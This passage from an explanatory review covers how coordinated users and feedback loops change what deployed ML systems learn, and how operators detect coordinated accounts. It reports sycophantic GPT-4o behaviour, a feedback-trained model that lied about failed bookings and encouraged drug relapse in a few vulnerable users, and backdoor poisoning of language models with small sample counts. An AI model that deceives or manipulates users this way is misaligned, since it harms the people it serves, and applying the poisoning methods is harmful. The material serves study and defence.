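An organiser can also choose the shape of the activity curve. If no one copies anyone, n is zero and λ(t) equals μ(t), so the curve follows the organiser's schedule. Someone with a thousand accounts could use twenty on the first day, a few more each day until the peak, and then slowly reduce the number. An operator who has only a single record of total activity, and knows nothing else about the outside causes, cannot distinguish this schedule from internal spread.

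Marketing is an everyday example of the problem. Film studios plan their publicity months ahead, yet Crane and Sornette's example of internal growth was a Harry Potter film. *The Dynamic of Information-Driven Coordination Phenomena* (Borge-Holthoefer, Perra and colleagues, 2015), a later study, has the same difficulty despite using more detailed data. It examined tweets about five events: protests in Spain and in Brazil, the discovery of the Higgs boson, a Hollywood blockbuster's release, and Google's purchase of Motorola. The researchers divided the tweets by region, measured how much one region's recent activity helped predict another's next activity, and looked for the time interval at which this influence was strongest.

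The interval shortened before four of the events, meaning that regions responded to one another more quickly as each event approached. Before the unexpected Motorola purchase, it stayed constant until the news broke. The method therefore separated sudden news from a gradual build-up. But it grouped the grassroots protests with the blockbuster, which Borge-Holthoefer and colleagues say was announced months early to excite fans. The researchers also chose their keywords after the events, when they knew which conversations mattered, whereas an operator would first have to notice the right conversation.

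The shape of a burst can still help an operator decide where to look. A sudden start suggests a cause at a particular moment, such as a headline, a holiday or a change to the product. If the operator finds no such cause, a hidden organiser becomes more likely, though members of a private group could also have sincerely passed on a message. Finding a headline does not rule out a campaign either. Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that coordinated accounts tend to become active in bursts during major events, when honest users are also busiest. To tell the two groups apart, an operator needs records of individual accounts and a null model that allows for popular items.

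### Organised cores and sincere crowds

The same event can also include both a campaign and a spontaneous movement. In a 1969 street experiment, recounted in the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, assistants of the psychologist Stanley Milgram stared up at nothing, and crowds of passers-by stopped to stare as well. Only the assistants were organised, and the passers-by were sincerely curious.

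Each of the models above allows a small core to do this. Take the crowd in which only one person rioted because nobody had threshold 1, and add one hired rioter. Two people are now active, which is enough for both people with threshold 2 to join, and the riot spreads until the hired rioter has caused 99 others to act. If the police remove the hired rioter once everybody has joined, the riot continues because the remaining 100 people still meet every threshold. On the help forum, two hired voters in place of Ann and Bob would lead every later user to vote up, whether or not the repair works. In a Hawkes process with n = 0.9, a campaign that contributes 100 actions produces about 1,000 in total, 900 of them by people it never contacted.

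The poisoned fraction is therefore a poor measure of the campaign's effect. An attacker who controls 1% of the accounts may still cause most of the change, because the attacker's votes can influence how real users vote. If the operator deletes only the attacker's votes, the votes they inspired remain. Deleting those too would discard real users' choices, including some they would have made anyway.

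Coordinated accounts do not always draw in many ordinary users. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 49,331 chains of retweets from the UK's 2019 general election. For each chain, they compared the number of ordinary users who had retweeted directly from a coordinated account with the most that the same number of accounts could have reached from the best positions in the chain. By this measure, the coordinated accounts had little influence. These were accounts that behaved unusually alike, and some may have belonged to genuine party supporters.

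The result was different for state-backed campaigns that a major platform had identified and removed. The researchers mapped who retweeted whom and simulated how a message would spread from the campaign's accounts. In several campaigns, it spread at least as far as a message that started from the same number of highly central accounts. This shows that the accounts were well placed to spread a message, but not that they persuaded anyone, because the simulation gives every link the same chance of passing the message on.

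Measuring a core's effect requires knowing what users would have done without it. Muchnik and colleagues could estimate this because they planted the votes themselves and left other comments untouched for comparison. An operator who discovers a core afterwards has no such comparison. An apparently similar audience is a poor substitute, because similar audiences can diverge by chance alone, as the Music Lab worlds did.

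## How can the system itself change what its users do?

In Music Lab and on the voting sites, people influenced one another through the counts and rankings the sites displayed. A deployed model can influence its users more directly, because it chooses the clips they watch or writes the answers they rate. Its operator then trains it on their reactions.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on its own loan records, the records will seem to confirm the prediction.

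Let θ (theta) stand for a model's weights. The distribution map D(θ) gives, for each possible model, the distribution of the data that the operator will collect after deploying it. Each retraining chooses the model that fits the latest data best:

θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θ(t))

where the loss measures how wrong a model is. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it gives rise to returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

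ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data distribution can move when the model changes by one unit. (The poisoned fraction, also written ε, is a different quantity.) γ is the minimum upward curvature of the loss around its lowest point, so a high γ means that one model fits the data clearly better than others. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks whenever this number is below 1.

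Suppose the video site's model is one number, θ, its estimate of the share of votes on cooking clips that are thumbs-up. The higher the estimate, the more of these clips the site shows, and viewers who see more of them come to like them more. The actual share is 0.20 + 0.5θ, so ε is 0.5. If the loss is the squared error, γ and β are both 2, and retraining converges because ε is less than γ/β, which is 1. An estimate of 0.20 produces a share of 0.30. When the site adopts 0.30 as its new estimate, the share rises to 0.35. The next retraining raises it to 0.375, and further rounds bring it closer to 0.40, where the estimate equals the share.

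Approval rises for several rounds without a campaign or outside event. It then levels off, and the log no longer shows any drift, although half of the approval still depends on the site's recommendations.

Feedback also enlarges changes that begin outside the system. If a campaign or honest drift adds 0.05 to the share of thumbs-up, the site shows more cooking clips, and the share eventually settles at 0.50, up from 0.40.

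With stronger feedback, small differences in the estimate can grow. If an estimate θ produces a share of 1.5θ − 0.20, kept between 0 and 1, retraining moves an estimate of 0.42 to 0.43, then 0.445, and eventually 1, while an estimate of 0.38 falls to 0. Retraining can also alternate forever, as when a navigation app keeps sending every driver to whichever road was empty the day before. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when feedback is strong, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute.

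Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always leads to the same data, which rules out outside change. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, drop this assumption:

D(θ, t) = (1 − α) D(θ) + α P(t)

Here α (alpha) is the share of the data that the model does not affect, and P(t) is the distribution of those data at time t. The condition becomes (1 − α)ε < γ/β, so outside data weaken the feedback. In the video example, even ε = 1.5 would be low enough if half the data came from elsewhere. But the stable model now changes whenever P(t) does, whether because of honest drift or a poisoning campaign, and retraining keeps up only if P(t) changes slowly.

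### Recommenders that change preferences

How a recommender affects its users depends partly on what its operator trains it to maximise. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared two kinds of recommender in a simulation. One maximised engagement with the user's next choice, and the other used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer sequence of choices. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. The researchers also made users with certain preferences more predictable, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving users towards those preferences.

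The long-sequence recommender concentrated the users' preferences in one region, and the short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers then scored the items users chose in two ways:

| Recommender | Engagement, by users' current preferences | Engagement, by users' initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-sequence | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-sequence, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

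An operator who measured only current engagement would choose the second recommender, whose users ended up with items that would not have appealed to them at the start. The penalty compared users' preferences with their initial ones and with those they would have developed under random recommendations. The random recommendations gave a rough estimate of "natural" change, though they influence people too. Because the researchers chose a setting that rewarded shifting preferences, the simulation shows that a recommender can have an incentive to shift them, but not how often real recommenders do.

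A recommender can make a brief change in user behaviour last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a real platform with a temporary content-moderation effort that aimed to promote social good. The effort changed what users did. The recommender learned from this behaviour and showed them more of some categories of content, and engagement remained higher after the effort ended.

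### Users who train their own feeds

People may also change their input while their tastes stay the same, because they know the system is learning from them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 of them. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions in which the player chose songs at random, so differences in behaviour could not result from differences in recommendations.

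The researchers randomly varied what participants believed. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others thought the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest received no such information.

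Participants who read about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who read about listening time. Those who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who did not, and skipped three more songs within five seconds. They also clicked other controls, such as pause, 6.9 more times. The instructions never mentioned these controls, so a wish to please the researchers cannot fully explain the results.

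In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms. Some avoided content they liked so that the platform would not show them too much of it. A new help page, or a popular post claiming that likes now count double, could therefore lead thousands of users to start pressing a button they used to ignore, each to improve their own feed.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

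Chatbot users who vote sincerely can also push a model in a direction that its operator rejects. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, using reinforcement learning with several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

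OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before release:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Live comparison (A/B test) with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests | These focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
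| A specific test for sycophancy | The release process did not include one |

OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' doubts. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

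The change did not need a coordinated campaign. Neither this account nor OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blames too much focus on short-term feedback, mentions organised or dishonest votes. Many people apparently prefer agreeable answers at the moment they vote. It is uncertain how much of the change the votes caused, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the vote signal removed. OpenAI also rolled back the flattering version quickly, so nobody knows how votes on it would have affected the next one.

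### Manipulating two users in a hundred

OpenAI's update reached ChatGPT users in general, which made the flattery easier to notice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that training on votes can also produce harmful behaviour towards only a few people. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers repeatedly trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

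The experiments used four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice on risky choices, and political questions. When every user was "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval, the model learned such behaviour within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, users could not see that the booking tool had failed, so the model learned to tell them it had booked their trip.

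Even when only 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from background information in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful wishes, such as a return to drug use, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

Countermeasures had limited success. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often helped more. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

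Williams and colleagues compare the targeted behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Attackers can plant backdoors by poisoning training data, but this experiment had no attacker, so a backdoor-like behaviour is not proof of poisoning. The simulated votes may differ from real ones, and the researchers consider some of their settings unrealistic. Still, the 2% result suggests that a small share of real users rewarding harmful answers could be enough to produce the behaviour.

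### Release dates and held-back users

If a new version caused a shift in user input, the shift should begin after its release. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. The range of concepts in users' messages narrowed suddenly after the release of new versions, and the narrowing persisted. This fits the paper's hypothesis that chatbots learn people's beliefs and reinforce them. In some cases, however, diversity increased over time.

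Timing alone is weak evidence that a release changed users' behaviour, because the release may also attract press coverage, new kinds of users or an organised protest. It is weaker still for a company such as Cursor, which releases new versions so often that almost any shift in behaviour will closely follow one.

A holdout group provides stronger evidence. Before a release, the operator randomly selects some users and keeps them on the old version. News and fashions should affect both groups equally, and so should a campaign whose accounts the operator has divided at random, so a difference between the groups points to the new version. Suppose the share of thumbs-up on the video site was 0.40 in both groups before a release:

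| Share with the new version | Share in the holdout group | Likely cause of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | The new version |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | Something outside the new version, such as news or a campaign |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | Mostly something outside, with about 0.02 from the new version |

If 10,000 held-back users each vote once and independently, the standard error of their share is about 0.005, so a difference of 0.02 is unlikely to be chance. The old version must not learn from the other group's votes, or the new version's effects will reach the held-back users too. The comparison cannot separate a campaign from emergent drift when both groups change equally. If users organise to vote down the new version in protest, only the group that has it will show a change, and the operator may mistake the protest for an ordinary effect of the system.

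A holdout group also doesn't show whether a change is good. OpenAI's live comparison before the GPT-4o release correctly showed that users liked the new version, and this result contributed to the wrong decision to release it.

The operator should set up a comparison group without the recommender before any shift occurs, because switching the recommender off later may not undo its effects. In an experiment on X, described in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), active US users were randomly assigned to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, 2,387 had follow data available. Among users who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. Among users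 who started with the algorithm, switching it off made no significant difference, because they kept following the accounts they had found through it. An operator who switches off a recommender only after noticing a shift may therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that the recommender was not responsible.

The comparison also has to last long enough. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) tested a new podcast recommender for eight weeks and warned that early measurements can severely underestimate lasting effects. Early measurements can also overestimate them when a novelty wears off. In a Microsoft experiment described in *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a page about an application's new features affected page views at first, but the effect was no longer significant by the end of the third week.

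Standard drift detectors can show that data have changed, but not whether the model caused the change. An operator without a holdout group can test for this by varying the predictions. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that divides cases into groups, gives each group a fixed prediction regardless of the truth, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If cases of one kind become more common whenever they receive a certain prediction, and less common after the swap, the predictions are probably the cause. In simulations without this effect, the method raised a false alarm in 0–20% of runs. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.172% of cases were fraud, and it has not been tried on a live system. It also requires deliberate errors, so a mail service that used it would have to deliver some spam and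 block some legitimate mail.

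## How few coordinated users can change what a system learns?

In the video site's running average, a group's influence is at most proportional to its size. If 1% of the voters coordinate, they can move the share of thumbs-up on cooking clips by no more than one percentage point. But many systems also learn what to predict in thousands of specific situations, and a few people can supply most of the evidence about a situation that hardly anyone else's data cover. An operator therefore can't assume that a small campaign will do little harm, or that a harmful one will be large enough to show up as a jump in votes.

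### Planting a rare signal

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* how large a group must be to change what a model learns. In algorithmic collective action, people with a shared goal agree on how each will change their own data so that a company's model learns something that serves them. The researchers have gig workers and consumers in mind and call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", but the mathematics is the same for a hostile group.

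Suppose some accounts on a mail service want the spam filter to let through any message that contains an odd phrase. They send one another messages with the phrase and mark each one "not spam". The phrase is the signal, and "not spam" is the target label. The group's success, S, is the share of ordinary messages that the filter would label "not spam" if someone added the phrase to them. Hardt and colleagues prove that

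S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε)] × ξ

In this formula, α (alpha) is the group's share of the data, which is the poisoned fraction if the group is hostile. ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly ordinary data with the signal point to a different label. ε measures how far the classifier is from the best possible one.

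Take a perfect classifier (ε = 0) and ordinary data that contradict the group as strongly as possible (Δ = 1). The middle factor is then 1. For a group of 1% and a signal found in 0.1% of ordinary data,

S ≥ 1 − (0.99/0.01) × 0.001 ≈ 0.90

This is because, out of 100,000 messages, the group sends 1,000, all with the phrase, and only 99 of the other 99,000 contain it. Among messages with the phrase, the group's labels therefore outnumber everyone else's by ten to one. The bound is below 100% because the filter also uses the rest of each message. In the worst case, the 99 ordinary messages closely resemble 99 of the group's and cancel them out.

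The rarer the signal, the fewer people the group needs:

| Share of ordinary data with the signal | Group size that guarantees 90% success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% |

These sizes are sufficient but not always necessary, so a smaller group may also succeed.

Making a model ignore useful information takes far more people. For example, video makers might want a ranking system to ignore the length of their clips. Hardt and colleagues prove a separate bound for this goal. If knowing the length changes the probability of a label by five percentage points on average, the bound guarantees 90% success only when half of all users take part.

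### Fewer than 125 résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés. They trained a small language model to label each résumé with occupations such as database administrator or web developer. Simulated participants inserted an unusual dash every 20 words and changed their résumé's label to a chosen occupation. The model consistently learned to connect the dash with that occupation when participants changed fewer than 125 résumés, well under 0.5% of the training data.

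When participants could change only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés in the chosen occupation, which was 1–5% of the dataset. Even then, the model added the occupation to its predictions but did not reliably rank it first. Control over the label therefore made a large difference. A feedback button gives users this control because their votes are used as labels.

Both methods worked less well when the researchers trained the model for fewer rounds. A model that fits its data closely also fits the group's data closely, so an operator cannot expect better training to solve the problem.

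Real groups are less disciplined than simulated ones. According to *Sync or Sink* (2025), a small group whose members follow the plan closely can sometimes achieve more than a larger group whose members make mistakes. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) found in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* that a second group acting at the same time can reduce the first group's effect by as much as 75%.

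An organiser also has to persuade people to join, since outsiders may get some of the benefit without doing any work. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, joining has a cost c, and outsiders receive a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile if the group's success, S(α), exceeds c/(1 − γ). If the cost is 0.2 and outsiders receive half the benefit, success must exceed 0.4. When the signal occurs in 0.1% of ordinary data, a group of about 0.17% of users is enough to guarantee that. Beyond this size everybody gains by joining, so a paid organiser may need to recruit only the first few members.

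### Fans who add one song

Rare situations also gave small groups an advantage in a music recommender. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who wanted a streaming service to recommend a new song. The researchers used a model that suggests songs to continue a playlist, a public version of one Deezer had deployed to all its users. They trained it on about a million playlists by Spotify users. Each fan's only change was to add the new song to one playlist.

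The new song's position in the playlist made a large difference. Small groups did best when each fan placed it directly after the rarest song in the playlist. Almost half of the songs in the data appear only once, so the model has very little evidence about what should follow them.

The table shows amplification, which is the share of other playlists for which the model recommended the song, divided by the share of playlists that fans had changed. An amplification of 1 means that the song's share of recommendations matched its share of the training data.

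| Playlists changed | Same early position in every playlist | Random position | After the rarest song |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 0 | 0 | 22.8 |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 0–0.02 | 3.4 | 16.4 |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 0–0.07 | 4.3 | 10.7 |

When 200 fans took part, the model recommended the song for about 0.5% of playlists, which is small in absolute terms but large for an unknown artist. At a group size of 0.025%, the song received about 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that was equally common in the data.

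Fans could find the rare songs without Deezer's or Spotify's internal data. When the researchers estimated rarity from stream counts on Spotify's website, a group with 1% of the playlists still achieved over 85% of the effect it would have had with complete information.

Overall recommendation quality barely changed. Even when fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations displaced a song that suited the listener. An operator would therefore be unlikely to detect the coordination by monitoring quality. The changed playlists might not look suspicious either, since listeners who discover a new song on their own also add it to their playlists.

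### Forty users and a "Not Interested" button

A small group can also have a large effect by using a button that other people seldom press. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) examines a type of recommender designed to limit unwanted videos. For each user, the recommender gives every video a risk score, which estimates how likely the user is to press "Not Interested". It hides videos that score above a cutoff and may replace them with videos the user has already watched without complaint.

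The operator sets one cutoff for everybody. To do so, it takes a sample of users and finds the cutoff that keeps the average share of unwanted videos in their feeds below the promised level, L. If a group in the sample reports many videos, the average rises, and the operator has to filter everyone's feed more strictly. De Toni and colleagues prove that if K of the Q users in the sample report a share r of their recommended videos, the average for everyone else has to stay below

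L − [K/(Q + 1)] × r

Suppose L is 0.2%. A group of 1% that reports a tenth of its videos uses up 0.1%, or half of the allowance.

The researchers simulated such groups with real data from Kuaishou, a large Chinese video platform. They put the average reporting rate at about 0.002% per user, though elsewhere they describe 0.1% as close to normal. If 1% of users report 1% of what they see, they report 0.01% of all videos shown. That is five times as many reports as everyone else makes if the normal rate is 0.002%, but only a tenth as many if it is 0.1%.

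De Toni and colleagues measured recommendation quality by nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which scores a ranked list from 0 to 1. A relevant video counts fully in first place, half as much in third place, and even less further down. The score is the sum of these values divided by the sum for the best possible order.

Forty coordinated users, or 1% of the sample, lowered nDCG for everyone else by up to 20% while reporting at most 1% of the videos they saw. When they reported 10%, up to 80% of the videos that other users received were repeats.

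This worst case requires the group to know the videos' risk scores, which the platform does not show users. The group has to report the videos with the lowest scores, because these stay in the feed even under strict filtering. When eight users reported a tenth of the videos they saw, nDCG fell by about 10% if they chose videos by risk score and by about 2% if they chose by number of likes.

Other users also saw fewer unwanted videos than the operator had promised. An operator who monitored only this figure would think the system was working unusually well.

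The group could not choose which content disappeared. When its members reported every video in one category, that category lost no more exposure than when they reported the same number of videos at random, because the cutoff depends on how many videos people report, not on which ones. But the researchers recalculated only the cutoff and kept the recommender and the risk scores fixed. If a platform also retrained its risk scores on the new reports, a group might be able to suppress a chosen category.

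A separate cutoff for each user, based only on that user's own reports, greatly reduced the damage. Under the strongest attack, it raised nDCG by about 0.3 compared with the shared cutoff and eliminated about 99% of the repeats, while still meeting the guarantee about unwanted videos. The group's reports then affected only its own members' feeds. These results come from a simulation on recorded data and might differ on a live platform.

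De Toni and colleagues point out that a few honest users who report many videos could have the same effect as the attackers. These users might be tired of seeing repeats, and their reports would then cause more repeats. Separate cutoffs help in this case too, so an operator can use them without first deciding whether the reports are hostile.

### One user's votes on a language model

A single person may be enough to change a language model that learns from votes. Hillel and colleagues planted false facts about the imaginary "wag" in Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters. They trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which (10%) came from the attacker.

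Before this training, the model preferred the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or in 65% when the attacker had also included a realistic question in each prompt.

Adding honest feedback gave only weak protection. In a second experiment, the attacker planted false financial news, such as an emergency rise in interest rates. With 1,000 poisoned examples and 2,000 honest ones, the model preferred the false headline in 85% of tests. With 10,000 honest examples, it still did so in 73%, even though the attacker's share of the data had fallen from 33% to 9%. The honest examples probably helped so little because they were about other subjects, so none contradicted the headlines.

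The attack accounts for only part of the 73%. Without any poisoned examples, the model already chose the false headlines about a third of the time. Hillel and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of a seven-billion-parameter model, which tends to make things up. A stronger model's greater factual knowledge might make it more resistant to false news, but would help less against claims about an animal that does not exist.

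The evidence is also narrow, covering only two imaginary things, four headlines and one coding flaw. The coding flaw took far more votes. The attacker supplied 2,000 of the 5,000 examples, and the model then preferred the insecure code in 53% of tests. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Hillel and colleagues add some breadth by reporting that the effect persists under two different training methods. But a commercial chatbot may filter its feedback and can collect far more than 10,000 honest votes, so these experiments cannot show how many false votes an attacker would need to change one.

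Research on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text before release, suggests that the number needed may not grow with the amount of honest data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

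The bound for planted signals helps explain this. If a phrase occurs nowhere else, ξ is zero and the bound guarantees success for a group of any size, but a real model still needs a minimum number of examples to learn the connection. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, which is closer to training on user feedback. They also found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour, so regular retraining may remove some of the effect.

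### When honest data dilute a small group

How well a system resists a coordinated group depends more on how much honest data covers the same subject as the group's data than on the total amount of honest data. If a chatbot's users cast thousands of votes on answers about a common painkiller, a few hundred false votes on those answers will probably have little effect. But a few hundred false votes on answers about a village restaurant may be the only votes on that subject, and ten million votes on other subjects will hardly dilute them.

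| What the system learns | Influence of a small group |
|---|---|
| An average over many votes on the same item | At most proportional to its share of the votes |
| To ignore a feature that is useful for prediction | Usually small |
| What to predict after a rare phrase, song or question | Potentially large, because few other people supply evidence |
| One cutoff for everybody, set from a rarely used button | Potentially large, if the group presses it much more than others do |
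| A separate cutoff for each user | Limited to the group's own feeds |

Even an average gives only partial protection if users can see it, because false votes can then influence later voters, as the planted up-votes on the news site did.

### Why a jump in volume is an unreliable alarm

Suppose a chatbot receives about 10,000 votes a day from users who act independently. Chance alone typically moves the daily total by about 100. An attacker who casts 200 votes over 20 days adds ten a day, too few to notice in the total. An alarm sensitive enough to react to ten extra votes would go off on almost half of all ordinary days. Weekends, holidays and news stories would set it off even more often.

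Counting votes separately for each subject would make the campaign easier to see, since ten votes a day about an animal that nobody had mentioned before are a clear change. But honest users also bring up new subjects every day, such as products, songs and people, so the operator would still have to decide which of these small increases to investigate.

If the attacker uses only one account, a search for coordinated accounts will find nothing. The operator may still notice that one account has cast 200 votes on a single subject. A cap on each account's influence would force the attacker to use more accounts, and similarities between those accounts might then reveal the campaign.

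## How are coordinated accounts found in activity records?

Spreading false votes over many accounts makes each account look harmless, but the accounts still have to target the same thing, so most detectors compare accounts with one another. For example, one account voting down a hotel recommendation is not odd, but it is much harder to explain why forty accounts vote down the same twelve recommendations, each time within the same hour. Researchers developed these methods mainly on Twitter and Facebook, where many accounts act on the same posts.

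### From actions to groups

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general procedure. One of their five case studies used tweets about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation that disinformation campaigns attacked during Syria's civil war. It went as follows:

1. Choose a type of action that an organiser would want many accounts to repeat. Here it was retweeting, which shows a message to more people.
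2. List which account acted on which item. The researchers dropped accounts with fewer than ten retweets, because these provided too little evidence.
3. Compute the similarity of each pair of accounts. A shared retweet counted for more if few other people had retweeted the same message.
4. Link similar accounts. The result is a coordination network, a graph that links accounts whose recorded actions are unusually alike or close in time.
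5. Prune the weak links. The researchers kept the strongest 0.5%.
6. Extract groups, here every set of accounts that the remaining links join directly or through other accounts.
7. Review the groups by hand.

The network contained one group that promoted messages in favour of the White Helmets and another that promoted messages against them.

The first step needs a guess about how a campaign works. In another case study, researchers looked for accounts that passed usernames to one another and found 23 that had taken the same name within five days. Few honest users would do that, so even one shared name is suspicious. Retweets need more care, and a time limit can help. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) mentions a separate analysis of attacks on the White Helmets that linked accounts only if they retweeted the same message within ten seconds of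 it appearing.

A longer time window catches slower campaigns but also more coincidences, and it takes more computing. In *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics*, Weber and Falzon (2021) searched 1.5 million tweets from the 2020 Republican convention for accounts that retweeted the same message. The search took under five minutes with a ten-second window and almost nine hours with a fifteen-minute one.

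### Five accounts and six answers

Suppose a chatbot gives nearly the same answer to everyone who asks one of six common questions, three of them about businesses in one village. Five accounts press thumbs-down on some of these answers on the same day:

| Account | Village hotel | Village restaurant | Village taxi | Headache pills | Income tax | Bicycle repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00 | 10:05 | 10:12 | | 18:00 | |
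| B | 10:20 | 10:31 | 10:40 | | | |
| C | 10:50 | 10:55 | 11:30 | 12:00 | | |
| D | 15:00 | 16:00 | 17:00 | | | |
| E | | | | 12:30 | | 20:00 |

Two votes match if they are on the same answer and at most an hour apart. The Jaccard similarity of two accounts is the number of matches divided by the number of distinct votes:

J = matches / (votes by the first + votes by the second − matches)

A and B have three matches, so J = 3/(4 + 3 − 3) = 0.75. B and C also score 0.75. A and C score 2/(4 + 4 − 2) = 0.33 because their taxi votes are 78 minutes apart. C and E share one vote and score 0.20. Every other pair scores zero.

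If the operator links accounts that score at least 0.5, A, B and C form a group, although A and C are connected only through B. Such chains can join accounts that have nothing to do with each other. Weber and Falzon describe a case in which one account matches a second early in the data and a third much later, for an unrelated reason. The combined network puts all three in one group.

D downvoted the same three answers as B, but hours later. With a one-day window, D and B would score 1, the highest possible value. D may belong to a campaign and have read the instruction late, or D may be a visitor who had a bad weekend in the village.

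### Fixed thresholds and degrees of coordination

The cut-off of 0.5 was arbitrary. A cut-off of 0.8 would find no group, and one of 0.15 would add E because of a single shared vote. In *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020) tried a range of cut-offs. They took the 1% of users who retweeted most in the month before the election, 10,782 in all, and linked them by the similarity of their retweets. They removed uninformative links with a statistical filter and divided the network into communities. They then raised the cut-off in small steps, repeating the division each time.

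They measured the degree of coordination by the share of links the threshold had removed, so at 0.9 only the strongest tenth remained. Most members of a community protesting against the "loan charge", a tax on disguised pay, were still connected at about 0.9. A community that attacked the Labour Party over antisemitism had a characteristic value of about 0.55, while the larger community of Labour supporters shrank steadily as the threshold rose. A single high cut-off would have kept the tax protesters but could have missed much of the community attacking Labour.

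A high coordination score does not measure malice or automation. The strongly coordinated communities included activists who were open about their grievance. Nizzoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between coordination and bot-detector scores, and in two of the three case studies where Pacheco and colleagues could check, most coordinated accounts looked human. The graded method also leaves the operator to decide how much coordination justifies action, which a fixed threshold would have settled.

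### CopyCatch and SynchroTrap

Facebook needed detectors that could act automatically on what they found. *CopyCatch* (2013), by Beutel, Xu and colleagues, describes one that looked for accounts buying or faking popularity for Facebook Pages. It treated a group of at least n users as suspicious if they had all liked the same m Pages and their Likes for each Page fell within one time window. The windows for different Pages could be months apart. The system also caught users who matched on most but not all of the Pages.

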